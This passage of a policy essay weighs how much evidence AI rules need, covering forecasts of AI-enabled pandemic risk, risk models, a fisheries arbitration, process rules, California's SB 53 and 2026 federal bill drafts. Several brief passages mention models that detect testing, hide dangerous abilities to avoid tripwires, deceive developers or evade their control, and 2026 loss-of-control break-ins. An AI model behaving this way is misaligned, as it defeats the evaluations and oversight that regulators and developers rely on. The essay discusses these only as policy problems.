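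Estimates like these are more useful to a legislator than a single probability of disaster, which already includes a guess about what governments will do. To judge a rule, she needs to compare the risk with and without it. Here the safeguards lower the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points, or at least 850 expected deaths a year. But that figure applies only if AI has enabled half of non-experts to make the virus, and novices fell far short of that in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

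Most of the study's participants expected that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

A later survey casts doubt on the conclusion that the annual risk is now 1.5%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues put nearly the same question to 77 people after o3 had reached the milestone, and the median answer was still 0.3%. The comparison is loose, because the people were different and the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. But if passing the virology test had multiplied the risk by five, the second panel's answer should have been much higher. Some of its members may not have known that AI had passed the test, or people may exaggerate the importance of a milestone when a survey asks them to imagine it.

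Parry and colleagues also asked their panel to predict the result of the laboratory trial before it was published. The median forecast was that 27% of people with AI and 12% of people with only the internet would complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Superforecasters came closest. The 17 virologists did worst, with median forecasts of 40% and 30%, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for beginners.

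Forecasters therefore underestimated how well AI would do in exams and overestimated how much it would help novices. The second error matters more for biological misuse, because an attacker has to do the laboratory work. It also shows that forecasters can overestimate AI's harmful effects even when they underestimate its abilities.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their risk estimate, nine raised it and the rest left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates also became much more alike, though this could partly be because forecasters moved towards the group's view.

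The panel also estimated the annual risk for different possible results of a repeat trial with newer models. The median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. Because the forecasters gave these estimates before seeing any such result, a government could later hold them to their estimates.

### Risk models and moving dates

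A risk model replaces one large guess with several smaller ones that different specialists can check. Australia's analysis of New Zealand apples was such a model, but the team had not properly supported some of its steps. Risk models for AI have even less data for each step. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's best estimate of the probability of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, but he warns that averages mislead when the uncertainty about a step spans several orders of magnitude.

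The average estimate of a risk can be much higher than the true risk probably is. Suppose a disaster requires four steps, and each is equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 50%. The average for each step is 30%, so the average risk is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. There is a 69% chance that the true risk is 0.25% or less, but the few combinations with mostly high probabilities raise the average. A government that has to decide today should still use the 0.8%, since that determines its expected losses. It can use the spread of possible risks to judge how much it might gain from research.

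Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer. Suppose that all four steps in a model depend on whether novices can learn laboratory skills from a chatbot, so that their probabilities are equally likely to be all 10% or all 50%. Each step averages 30%, and multiplying those averages gives a risk of 0.8%. The correct average risk is 3.1%, almost four times as high. Modelers should therefore state which steps share a cause.

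Models of AI progress are also sensitive to assumptions. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put this milestone three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the new model assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before then. Three months later, in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one author's median date had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

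*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that AI was progressing about 70–90% as fast as the same group had predicted in *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario. The update also changed the group's model to account for the training that developers need to do before they can apply software improvements. With this change, the model gave a lower probability of a very sudden jump in capabilities.

These revisions show how little a government can rely on a particular date, although forecasters are right to revise their estimates when the evidence changes. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing one parameter of the AI Futures Project's model could move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. The parameter describes whether the length of the tasks that AI can complete is growing faster than exponentially. The AI Futures Project's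 dates also depend on what governments do. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible, so they are not forecasts for a world with strict regulation.

### No reference class, no theory and no track record

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore probabilities of human extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways, none of which works for extinction from AI.

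The usual way to estimate a risk is to count similar past cases, called a reference class. An insurer prices a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing a class is harder for political events, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters can still learn from comparisons. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. We can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

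Another way to estimate the risk of an event that has never been observed is to use a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and the relationship between an asteroid's size and its frequency lets them estimate how often a large one will hit. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has an equivalent theory for AI. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal explains that a trend in deaths caused by AI would not be an adequate substitute, because there have been too few deaths to establish a trend and because it would describe current AI instead of the future systems that people worry about.

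Without cases or theory to draw on, a forecaster can only ask people to trust her judgement because of her record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction, and that scores cannot reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, but one never gives an answer below 1%. Using the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be confident which one is better.

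This last claim is too strong, because a government could test forecasters on rare events. The number of questions needed is so large because the two forecasters answer different questions and only one question in a hundred involves an event rarer than 1%. If they answered the same questions, and were compared only on rare events using a score that penalizes such errors more heavily, about a thousand questions would be enough. Large exaggerations are even easier to detect. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose real chance is one in a million, probably none will happen, and by the rule of three that is already good evidence that 1% was too high. The government still couldn't know whether someone who is good at estimating dam failures is also good at estimating the risk from superintelligence, so the argument about track records holds in a weaker form.

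Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, arguing that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify the numbers. But the tournament's results, published later, showed that forecasters had greatly underestimated AI progress. This makes an overall bias towards alarm less obvious, though it does not show that the extinction estimates are too low, since those depend on much more than AI progress.

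The argument is strongest against extinction probabilities and gets weaker as the hazard becomes more specific. Disease outbreaks and laboratory accidents have happened before, biologists understand how pathogens spread, and researchers can measure parts of what AI contributes. The estimate of 0.3% for a large epidemic is still largely a judgement, but it rests on more evidence than an estimate for extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, though they warn that a milestone such as an exam score may mean little in practice. Casper and colleagues quote a more sweeping statement from Narayanan and Kapoor's book, that estimating the probability of risk from artificial general intelligence "is not meaningful". The objection in the essay is empirical, and Narayanan and Kapoor allow that better evidence could one day answer it.

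### Deciding without an agreed probability

A government that refuses to name a probability still acts as if it had one. If a rule has an evidence threshold of 1%, a government that rejects it on cost grounds is treating the hazard as less than 1% likely, and one that adopts it is treating the hazard as more likely than that. If the government states its number, other people can at least dispute it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, makes the related point, in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that probabilities let people track who predicts AI progress accurately.

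This reply shows that governments cannot avoid probabilities, but not that any particular expert's probability is a good one. Narayanan and Kapoor are also concerned with legitimacy. A minister who restricts what people may publish has to give them reasons they could accept, and "the median forecaster said 3%" is a weak reason. They therefore recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. A reader of their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, objected that the risk could also turn out to be high, so a policy should help in that case too.

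Both demands are reasonable, and a government can meet them by testing a rule against the whole range instead of choosing one number. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the forecasters put the annual risk of a large outbreak between 0.005% and 1%, a 200-fold range. Suppose such an outbreak would cost $1 trillion and that each of three rules would halve its probability:

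| Annual cost of the rule | Risk above which it is worthwhile | If the risk is 0.005% | If it is 0.3% | If it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 0.004% | Worthwhile | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| $500 million | 0.1% | Not worthwhile | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| $20 billion | 4% | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile |

The forecasters' disagreement doesn't affect the decision on the cheapest or the most expensive rules. The government needs to know who is right only for the $500 million rule, so it should spend its research budget there. The method can't produce unanimity, because a quarter of the forecasters gave estimates below 0.005%. The method also depends on a forecast of how well the rule would work.

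### Sandeels and a simulated North Sea

In 2025 three arbitrators had to decide whether a simulation was good enough to support a protective ban on fishing for sandeels, small eel-like fish that seabirds, seals and larger fish eat. European boats, mostly Danish, catch sandeels for fishmeal and oil. In March 2024 the UK closed the English part of the North Sea to sandeel fishing, and Scotland closed all Scottish waters. The EU complained under its trade agreement with the UK, which requires each side to base fisheries measures on the "best available scientific advice" and to consider whether they are proportionate.

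For the English ban, government scientists updated a published model of the North Sea's food web. In their simulation, closing all UK waters to sandeel fishing increased the total weight of seabirds by 7% in about ten years. The EU identified several flaws. The scientists had assumed that 58% of the sandeels caught in the North Sea came from UK waters, but had left out Norwegian catches. The EU put the share at 39%. The model also spread predators evenly across the sea and treated sandeels of all ages alike, although some seabirds feed their chicks young fish that the boats do not target.

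The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Ruling* (2025) accepts that the predicted 7% increase in seabirds was probably too high. But seabirds would still increase by 4% with a share of 38%, the lowest the scientists had tried. Omitting Norwegian catches appeared to change the size of the benefit but not eliminate it, and the tribunal did not consider the omission serious enough to disqualify the advice. The EU had also failed to show that the data for a more detailed model were reasonably obtainable.

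The tribunal required scientific advice to be objective, transparent, based on evidence and methodologically rigorous. Howe, Bruc and Maltese Zuffo (2025), in *Fishing in Uncharted Waters*, note that these criteria resemble the WTO's. "Available" advice included advice that a government could reasonably have obtained when it made the decision, so officials could not defend a decision by saying they had not asked for the advice. A challenger had to show that the flaws in the advice were material, but did not have to build a rival model.

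The scientists' range for the increase in seabirds, based on the 58% share, was 6% to 8%, which did not include the 4% that resulted from the lower share. A model's range often covers only the uncertainty that the modellers included, and a different assumption can lead to an answer outside it. Anyone who reads a narrow range from an AI risk model should check which assumptions were held fixed.

Besides the simulation, the same advice included a review of research on how much seabirds depend on sandeels, which the EU did not challenge. The tribunal said that ecosystem models are generally used with other evidence, and it did not have to decide whether the English ban could have stood without the simulation. The Scottish government had relied on a review of existing research instead of the model, and its ban passed the scientific test too. The tribunal also left open whether a precautionary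 approach could justify a measure whose scientific basis was inadequate.

The English ban failed for a different reason. British officials had considered the cost to European boats, about £41 million a year in lost revenue. But they had not properly considered the EU's treaty right to fish in UK waters until June 2026, or why the closure was too urgent to wait until then. The tribunal held that they had not had proper regard to proportionality. The Scottish ban passed this test. Howe and colleagues point out that the fault lay in how the UK had made the decision, so it could keep the English ban if it followed a better process. The UK government said it would act in good faith to comply.

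The food-web model had advantages that AI risk models lack. Scientists had developed its first version over six years, had it peer-reviewed, and later fitted it to data from 1991 to 2013. Modellers cannot fit a model of AI catastrophe to comparable data, because no such catastrophe has happened. A similar tribunal would probably give such a model much less weight, unless the modellers could support its individual steps with experiments.

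### What a forecast can support

A forecast of capability can be enough to justify preparation, such as paying for tests, hiring inspectors or drafting a rule in advance. These measures cost little if the forecast is wrong. Because forecasts are often wrong by years, a government should be reluctant to tie a rule to a forecast date. A rule on biological safeguards planned for 2030, when experts expected AI to match top virologists, would have come about five years late. If the rule had instead taken effect once a model passed the virology test, it would have applied from 2025.

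A forecast of harm can justify a rule on its own only if the rule would be worth its cost even if the risk were near the bottom of the range of credible estimates. For a rule like the $500 million one, a government also needs evidence that narrows the range, such as a laboratory trial with current models or a mechanism as well understood as seabirds' dependence on sandeels. Forecasts can help the government choose which evidence to collect. The panel's answers suggest that repeating the laboratory trial could move the estimated risk from 0.3% to 1.3%, depending on how many novices succeeded, so the trial would be a better use of money than another survey.

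## Matching the burden of a rule to the evidence for it

A cheap rule that a government can easily withdraw needs less evidence than a costly rule that lasts. This follows from the threshold formula, in which a rule's evidence threshold is its cost divided by the loss it would prevent. Suppose that a hazard, if real, will cause a loss of $1 trillion, and that a government can choose among five rules, each of which includes the lighter ones above it. The figures are invented:

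| Rule | Cost | Loss prevented if the hazard is real | Threshold compared with no rule | Threshold compared with the next lighter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | $20 million | $10 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Mandatory testing | $200 million | $50 billion | 0.4% | 0.45% |
| Outside audits | $500 million | $80 billion | 0.6% | 1% |
| Licensing | $20 billion | $400 billion | 5% | 6% |
| Ban | $500 billion | $950 billion | 53% | 87% |

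Someone who thinks the hazard is 60% likely should prefer a ban to no rule. But licensing would already prevent $400 billion of the loss, and at 60% the extra protection from a ban is not worth another $480 billion. Anyone who proposes a ban therefore has to show both that the hazard is likely and that lighter rules would not work.

The cost of a rule also depends on how long it lasts. If the licensing law became entrenched and ended up costing $200 billion while preventing the same loss, its threshold would rise from 5% to 50%. A cheap rule can still be a bad one if it prevents little of the loss. If the reporting duty prevented only $100 million of it, its threshold would be 20%, higher than the licensing law's original 5%.

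### What each rule needs evidence of

Different kinds of rules can require evidence about different things. To justify a reporting duty, a government needs some sign of a hazard and some reason to think that companies know things it does not. The break-ins of 2026 provide both kinds of evidence for loss of control, and the exam results and laboratory trials are probably enough for biological misuse.

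Mandatory testing makes sense only if the tests can distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. Lofgren's objection that the tests did not exist yet applies most strongly to this requirement. Tests of biological knowledge and hacking ability have improved a lot since 2024, but tests of how a model behaves are less reliable because models can often detect that they are being tested.

To justify outside audits, a government needs evidence that developers' own accounts are incomplete or too favourable. This evidence is about the companies, so it can be strong even when the hazard is doubtful. METR found such evidence when it read Anthropic's internal risk report.

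Licensing requires a higher probability of danger and a test reliable enough to base refusals on. In the earlier example of a capability test that rarely flags safe models, a flagged model had an 82% chance of being dangerous, so a regulator could reasonably refuse to license it. A model flagged by the behavioural test that some dangerous models recognised had an 18% chance of being dangerous, so more than four in five refusals based on that test would be mistakes.

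Some American lawmakers already want to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports on a September bill that would make the ban permanent and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry. The ban would take away no existing product. Its burden would be small if superintelligence turned out to be impossible, but large if superintelligence could be built safely or if the legal definition also covered ordinary research. The ban's permanence is the hardest part to justify, because researchers might later find a safe way to build superintelligence.

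### The case for a high standard

Five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, 17 researchers published a short statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argue that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard", because major legislation may do more harm than good if its drafters do not clearly understand the risks it is meant to address.

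Measuring AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people can already do without it, helps in choosing a rule as well as in estimating the size of the risk. If a novice could learn as much from a library, restricting AI models would impose the full burden of the rule and prevent very little harm.

The group also proposed a "blueprint" that would specify in advance how to respond to certain conditions, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve could still agree on what to do if a model passed a certain test. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, published a similar proposal for "tripwires" in 2024. For instance, no restriction would apply until a model could give dangerous advice, at which point its developer might have to reliably prevent even a determined person from getting that advice out of it.

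A tripwire's reliability depends on its test. Restrictions tied to the virology test would have applied from April 2025, even though AI did not help novices complete the core laboratory tasks that summer. A model that hides a dangerous ability could also avoid triggering the tripwire. These problems are a reason to attach only moderate restrictions to any single test, and to require some reporting before any test gives an alarming result.

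Bommasani and colleagues did not define "highly committal" or say how high the standard should be. The phrase presumably covers licensing and bans, but probably not a registry of capable models. They thought a registry might improve transparency, although they wanted more research on which models such duties should apply to.

In 2025 all 17 researchers and three others made more specific recommendations. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require major companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers from legal action. They also recommended stronger defences outside the AI industry, for example at companies that sell biological materials. Such defences need less evidence to justify them than most AI rules do, because they also work against attackers who don't use AI.

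### The case for rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is skewed, so a government that waits for more of it may be waiting for the wrong evidence. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding of a risk can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, which would help people understand the risk.

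Part of the skew comes from companies choosing what to publish. Suppose half of all internal safety studies are worrying, and companies publish every reassuring study but only a fifth of the worrying ones. Then one in six published studies will be worrying. Outsiders could correct for this if they knew the publication rates, but they usually don't.

Even a reviewer with unusual access can run into this problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. A law could let a regulator see the whole document without making it public.

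Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can train a language model not to insult a group of people and count how often it does so anyway. Subtler prejudice in the associations the model makes is harder to detect, and Casper and colleagues say it persists after such training. They also point out that most academic computer scientists have worked for large technology companies or taken money from them.

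The skew can also go the other way, because researchers who worry about AI have reasons to publish striking failures. Summerfield and colleagues found weak methods in studies of this kind. A duty to report all results, including dull ones, would correct both biases.

Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They put a passage from the letter by Lofgren and other members of Congress next to a doctor's 1965 testimony about tobacco and a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and ask readers to guess which is which. The passages sound alike, but the evidence of harm was very different. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, while nobody in 2024 had comparable evidence about AI and mass casualties. The better lesson from tobacco is that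 anyone who asks for more evidence should say how much would be enough, because otherwise they can keep asking indefinitely.

The rules that protect the ozone layer are a more useful precedent. They became more demanding as the evidence improved. In 1974 two chemists predicted that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. The United States banned them from most spray cans in 1978, when substitutes were easy to find and nobody had yet seen the ozone hole. British scientists reported the hole in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed to cut production of the gases, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out.

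Casper and colleagues list 15 objectives for governments that want better evidence about AI:

| Type | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Institutions | A government institute to study AI risks and evaluate systems |
| Registration and documentation | Registration of advanced models; basic information and intended uses; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring after release; security measures; use of computing power; shutdown procedures |
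| Accountability | Access to these documents, redacted for the public and complete for the authorities; power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its peers |
| Other sources of information | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports |

None of these objectives depends on a particular theory of what will go wrong. An incident report could reveal a cyberattack, a failure of control or a kind of harm nobody had thought of. By February 2025, when the list appeared, the EU had adopted most of the objectives at least in part, while the United States had fully adopted only the first.

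The two groups now agree more than their 2024 and 2025 papers suggest. Both want testing, disclosure, incident reports and protection for independent research. Casper and colleagues are more willing to make these compulsory right away, and more suspicious of people who ask for delay. They complain that five of the 2024 paper's 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta and several founders of technology companies, had commercial ties that the paper did not disclose. It should have disclosed them, but they do not make the argument for a high standard wrong.

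### Where process rules can go wrong

A reporting duty can be worthwhile even if it prevents no harm directly, because a report might change what the government does next. Suppose a government puts the probability of the hazard in the first table at 3%, which is too low to justify licensing. It could require reports that would raise an alarm half the time if the hazard is real and 1% of the time if it isn't. An alarm would increase the government's estimate to 61%, and it would then adopt licensing. If the alarm comes in time, the reports are worth about $5.5 billion on average and cost $20 million.

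If the government had initially put the probability at 0.05%, an alarm would raise it to only 2.4%, which is still too low for the government to adopt licensing. The reports wouldn't change its decision. Process rules therefore need some initial evidence too, much as Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement requires some basis for thinking that a risk exists. They need much less of it, particularly when the same reports cover many hazards.

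This example works only if the reports are informative. A company can meet a duty to "describe its approach to safety" with forty pages that would read the same for a safe model and a dangerous one. The rule should require information that would differ between the two, such as the number of attempts in a red-team exercise and the results that counted against release.

Companies also have legal reasons to keep such documents vague. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide that warns businesses about engineers who mention possible defects in emails, because an opponent's lawyer could later use the emails in court. They think compulsory documentation would overcome this, since courts and the public could compare companies' practices and careless companies would look bad. That could work for facts that companies must record by law, but it is less likely to work for an engineer's private doubts,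 which the company could still discourage people from writing down. Protecting whistleblowers may be a better way to learn about those doubts.

Paperwork also costs money, and the burden is heaviest for small firms. Compliance costs of $5 million a year would be 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and 50% for one with $10 million. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading developers have already promised to do the most burdensome things on the list. For those companies the extra cost is probably small, and a law would stop them from quietly abandoning their promises. But this doesn't help small companies that made no such promises, so a law needs an exemption based on size.

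Another worry is that light rules will grow into heavy ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers that stricter rules were needed, and that a democracy should not be protected from such information. That is a good reply when information is the reason the rules change, but rules can also grow because an agency wants more power or officials feel pressure to respond to a scandal. A blueprint like the one Bommasani's group proposed would help, especially if it also stated which results would lead to lighter rules.

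The line between the two kinds of rule is blurred. A duty to register a model is a process rule, but it works as a licence if an official can refuse the registration. A duty to store models securely limits only how a developer works, yet it could be a heavier burden than a ban on some minor use. A government should therefore set the evidence threshold by how burdensome a rule is and how easily it can be undone, whatever the rule is called.

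### What existing laws treat as enough

A year after the veto, Newsom signed a lighter law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe its main provisions as "evidence-generating transparency measures". Newer laws in other places resemble it:

| Law | What brings a developer or model under it | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
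|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations in training; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same two figures | Similar, but report within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" duties | More than 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the European Commission | Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure | Duties since August 2025; Commission can enforce them since August 2026 |

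An operation here is a single calculation, such as one multiplication, that a computer performs during training. Under each of these laws, a large enough training run triggers the main duties, and the government does not have to show first that the model is dangerous. That is defensible for duties this light, and it avoids the circular problem of the government needing information from reports to justify requiring them.

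SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks, defined as a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. These figures set a minimum severity for the harm but no minimum probability. Developers must explain how they assess such risks but may set their own limits on them.

New York's legislature originally went further and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act dropped this prohibition but kept the reporting duties. Illinois has followed with a similar law, SB 315. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which also covers bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, reports signs of a consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks.

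The EU's duties are heavier and begin at a tenth of the computing power. But the EU only presumes that models above this threshold are dangerous. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk because of what it can do. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk if an official evaluation of the model causes "serious and substantiated concern". This more intrusive step therefore requires evidence, though the standard is vague.

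Laws meant to gather evidence can fail to cover the most useful kind. SB 53 defines a reportable incident mostly by death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its developer also counts, if it happens outside a test for such behaviour and shows that catastrophe has become more likely. The 2026 break-ins were valuable near misses, but they probably fell outside this definition because they injured nobody and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its cases.

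*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November study of SB 53, recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, strengthen arrangements for evaluating models, and respond to the possibility that AI will take over AI research entirely. California still has to build the verification part of the "trust but verify" approach, which comes from the *California Report* by Bommasani and colleagues.

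### The proposals of autumn 2026

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only for severe harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the harm would have to reach $1 billion in damage or about 50 deaths or serious injuries. An independent evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal judge. *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that the threat would have to be "imminent".

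A lower limit on expected harm is reasonable for a power this drastic, though some people mocked the draft because its limit would let through a model expected to kill 49 people. If blocking a leading model for a few months costs its developer and users $5 billion, the order isn't worth issuing to prevent $1 billion of damage, even if that damage is certain. But if the order would prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion, a 0.5% probability of that disaster would justify it. A judge who has to find an "imminent" threat would almost certainly require a higher probability, so the draft is too strict where the stakes are highest.

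Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected much the same approach in 2008, when it criticised a panel for replacing a government's risk assessment with the panel's own. The judge would also have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. Read literally, the draft would include the harm of a false alarm in the threshold formula but leave out the harm of a missed hazard, which gives a threshold of 100%. A sensible judge would not read it that way, but the law should not depend on the judge's good sense.

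The draft's purpose is reasonable, since a court can stop an administration from blocking a model for political reasons. Hashim thinks the government's recent treatment of Anthropic explains much of the draft, and praises its provisions on security and containment failures. But the draft would also override state laws on advanced AI and let evaluators certify themselves. After the criticism, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

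*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What decides whether a model can be released | Who tests it | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
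| Anthropic's draft | The government has to convince a judge of an imminent catastrophic risk | Evaluators who certify themselves | Draft, with revisions promised |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | The government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | Bill, not passed |
| MONITOR Act | The developer needs approval first | Independent organisations | Bill, not passed |
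| SAFE AI Act | The model has to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | Government evaluators inside the company | Discussion draft |

Anthropic's draft and the MONITOR Act differ mainly in how they treat inconclusive tests. The draft lets the release go ahead, because the government cannot prove its case, while the MONITOR Act keeps the model off the market until the regulator is satisfied. Tests of AI behaviour are often inconclusive, so this difference could decide more cases than any numerical limit. Licensing would be easier to defend for biological and cyber capabilities, where tests are better, than for hidden misalignment, where a regulator might have no good grounds for either approving or refusing a model.

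The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Besides setting safety standards, it would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or limit the inputs used to develop them. This could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues see the Act's timing as its biggest problem because most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

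Such emergency powers impose little burden until somebody uses them, so it takes little evidence to justify creating them but much more to justify using them. For the first year and a half, however, the Secretary might have to decide whether to use them without the tests and standards that the rest of the act would provide. It would be better to start the reporting and testing duties at once, since they add little burden and the later decisions depend on them.

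Congress may not pass any of these proposals soon. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Only one of the three stronger proposals, the SAFE AI Act, has a Republican backer.

### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

Laws use training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, because it is known before the model exists and is fairly easy to count. More compute has usually produced more capable models, but it is only loosely linked to danger. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was "no solid evidence" behind the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI, and Newsom made a similar complaint about SB 1047.

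Casper and colleagues admit that compute is a poor proxy but defend using it in process rules. Until governments can evaluate models well themselves, they may have nothing better. If a threshold is too low, some companies will fill in forms unnecessarily, but that is a small burden compared with the benefit of knowing who is building the most advanced models.

This defence deals with false alarms, but the larger problem in 2026 is missed hazards. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), some of these models set new performance records, and Kaplan credits better algorithms. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic clarified that the figure includes the later stages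 of training.

Most of the year's Claude models therefore fall below the threshold in SB 53. Anthropic is probably still covered, because the law applies to a developer with even one model above the threshold. A reply to backslashN points out that the statement does not rule out Anthropic's most powerful models being that large. But SB 53 requires a separate report before release only for models that exceed 10²⁶ operations. The EU's rules would still cover any model above 10²⁵.

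Every fixed threshold has this problem. Suppose that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. Matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 would then take about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2026, too few to trigger even the EU's presumption. A government can keep lowering the threshold, but the rule will then cover more and more harmless models as well.

One alternative is to measure how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, known as pretraining loss. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later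 stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but a lower score, 137 compared with 149.

Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which could create other safety problems. Anthropic would rather measure a finished model's abilities, its capacity to escape monitoring and how much AI contributes to building new AI, and have independent evaluators check the results. These measures are closer to what people are worried about. However, a developer can make them only once it has a model to test, and the results depend on how well the testers bring out the model's abilities. Anthropic also has an interest in which measure governments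 choose.

A government can use compute to assign the initial, light duties and capability to assign the heavier ones. It should also be able to extend the rules to a model that uses little compute but does well on dangerous tasks, as the European Commission can. If the government uses compute only to decide who has to register, a mistake causes some unnecessary paperwork or leaves a gap that it can close later. The same mistake in deciding who needs a licence could delay a harmless model for months or let a dangerous one out without review. Using compute to decide what to ban would be worse still, because developers would have a strong incentive to train just below the limit, and the 2026 Claude models show how much developers can achieve there.

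## A provisional AI rule put through the trade-law test

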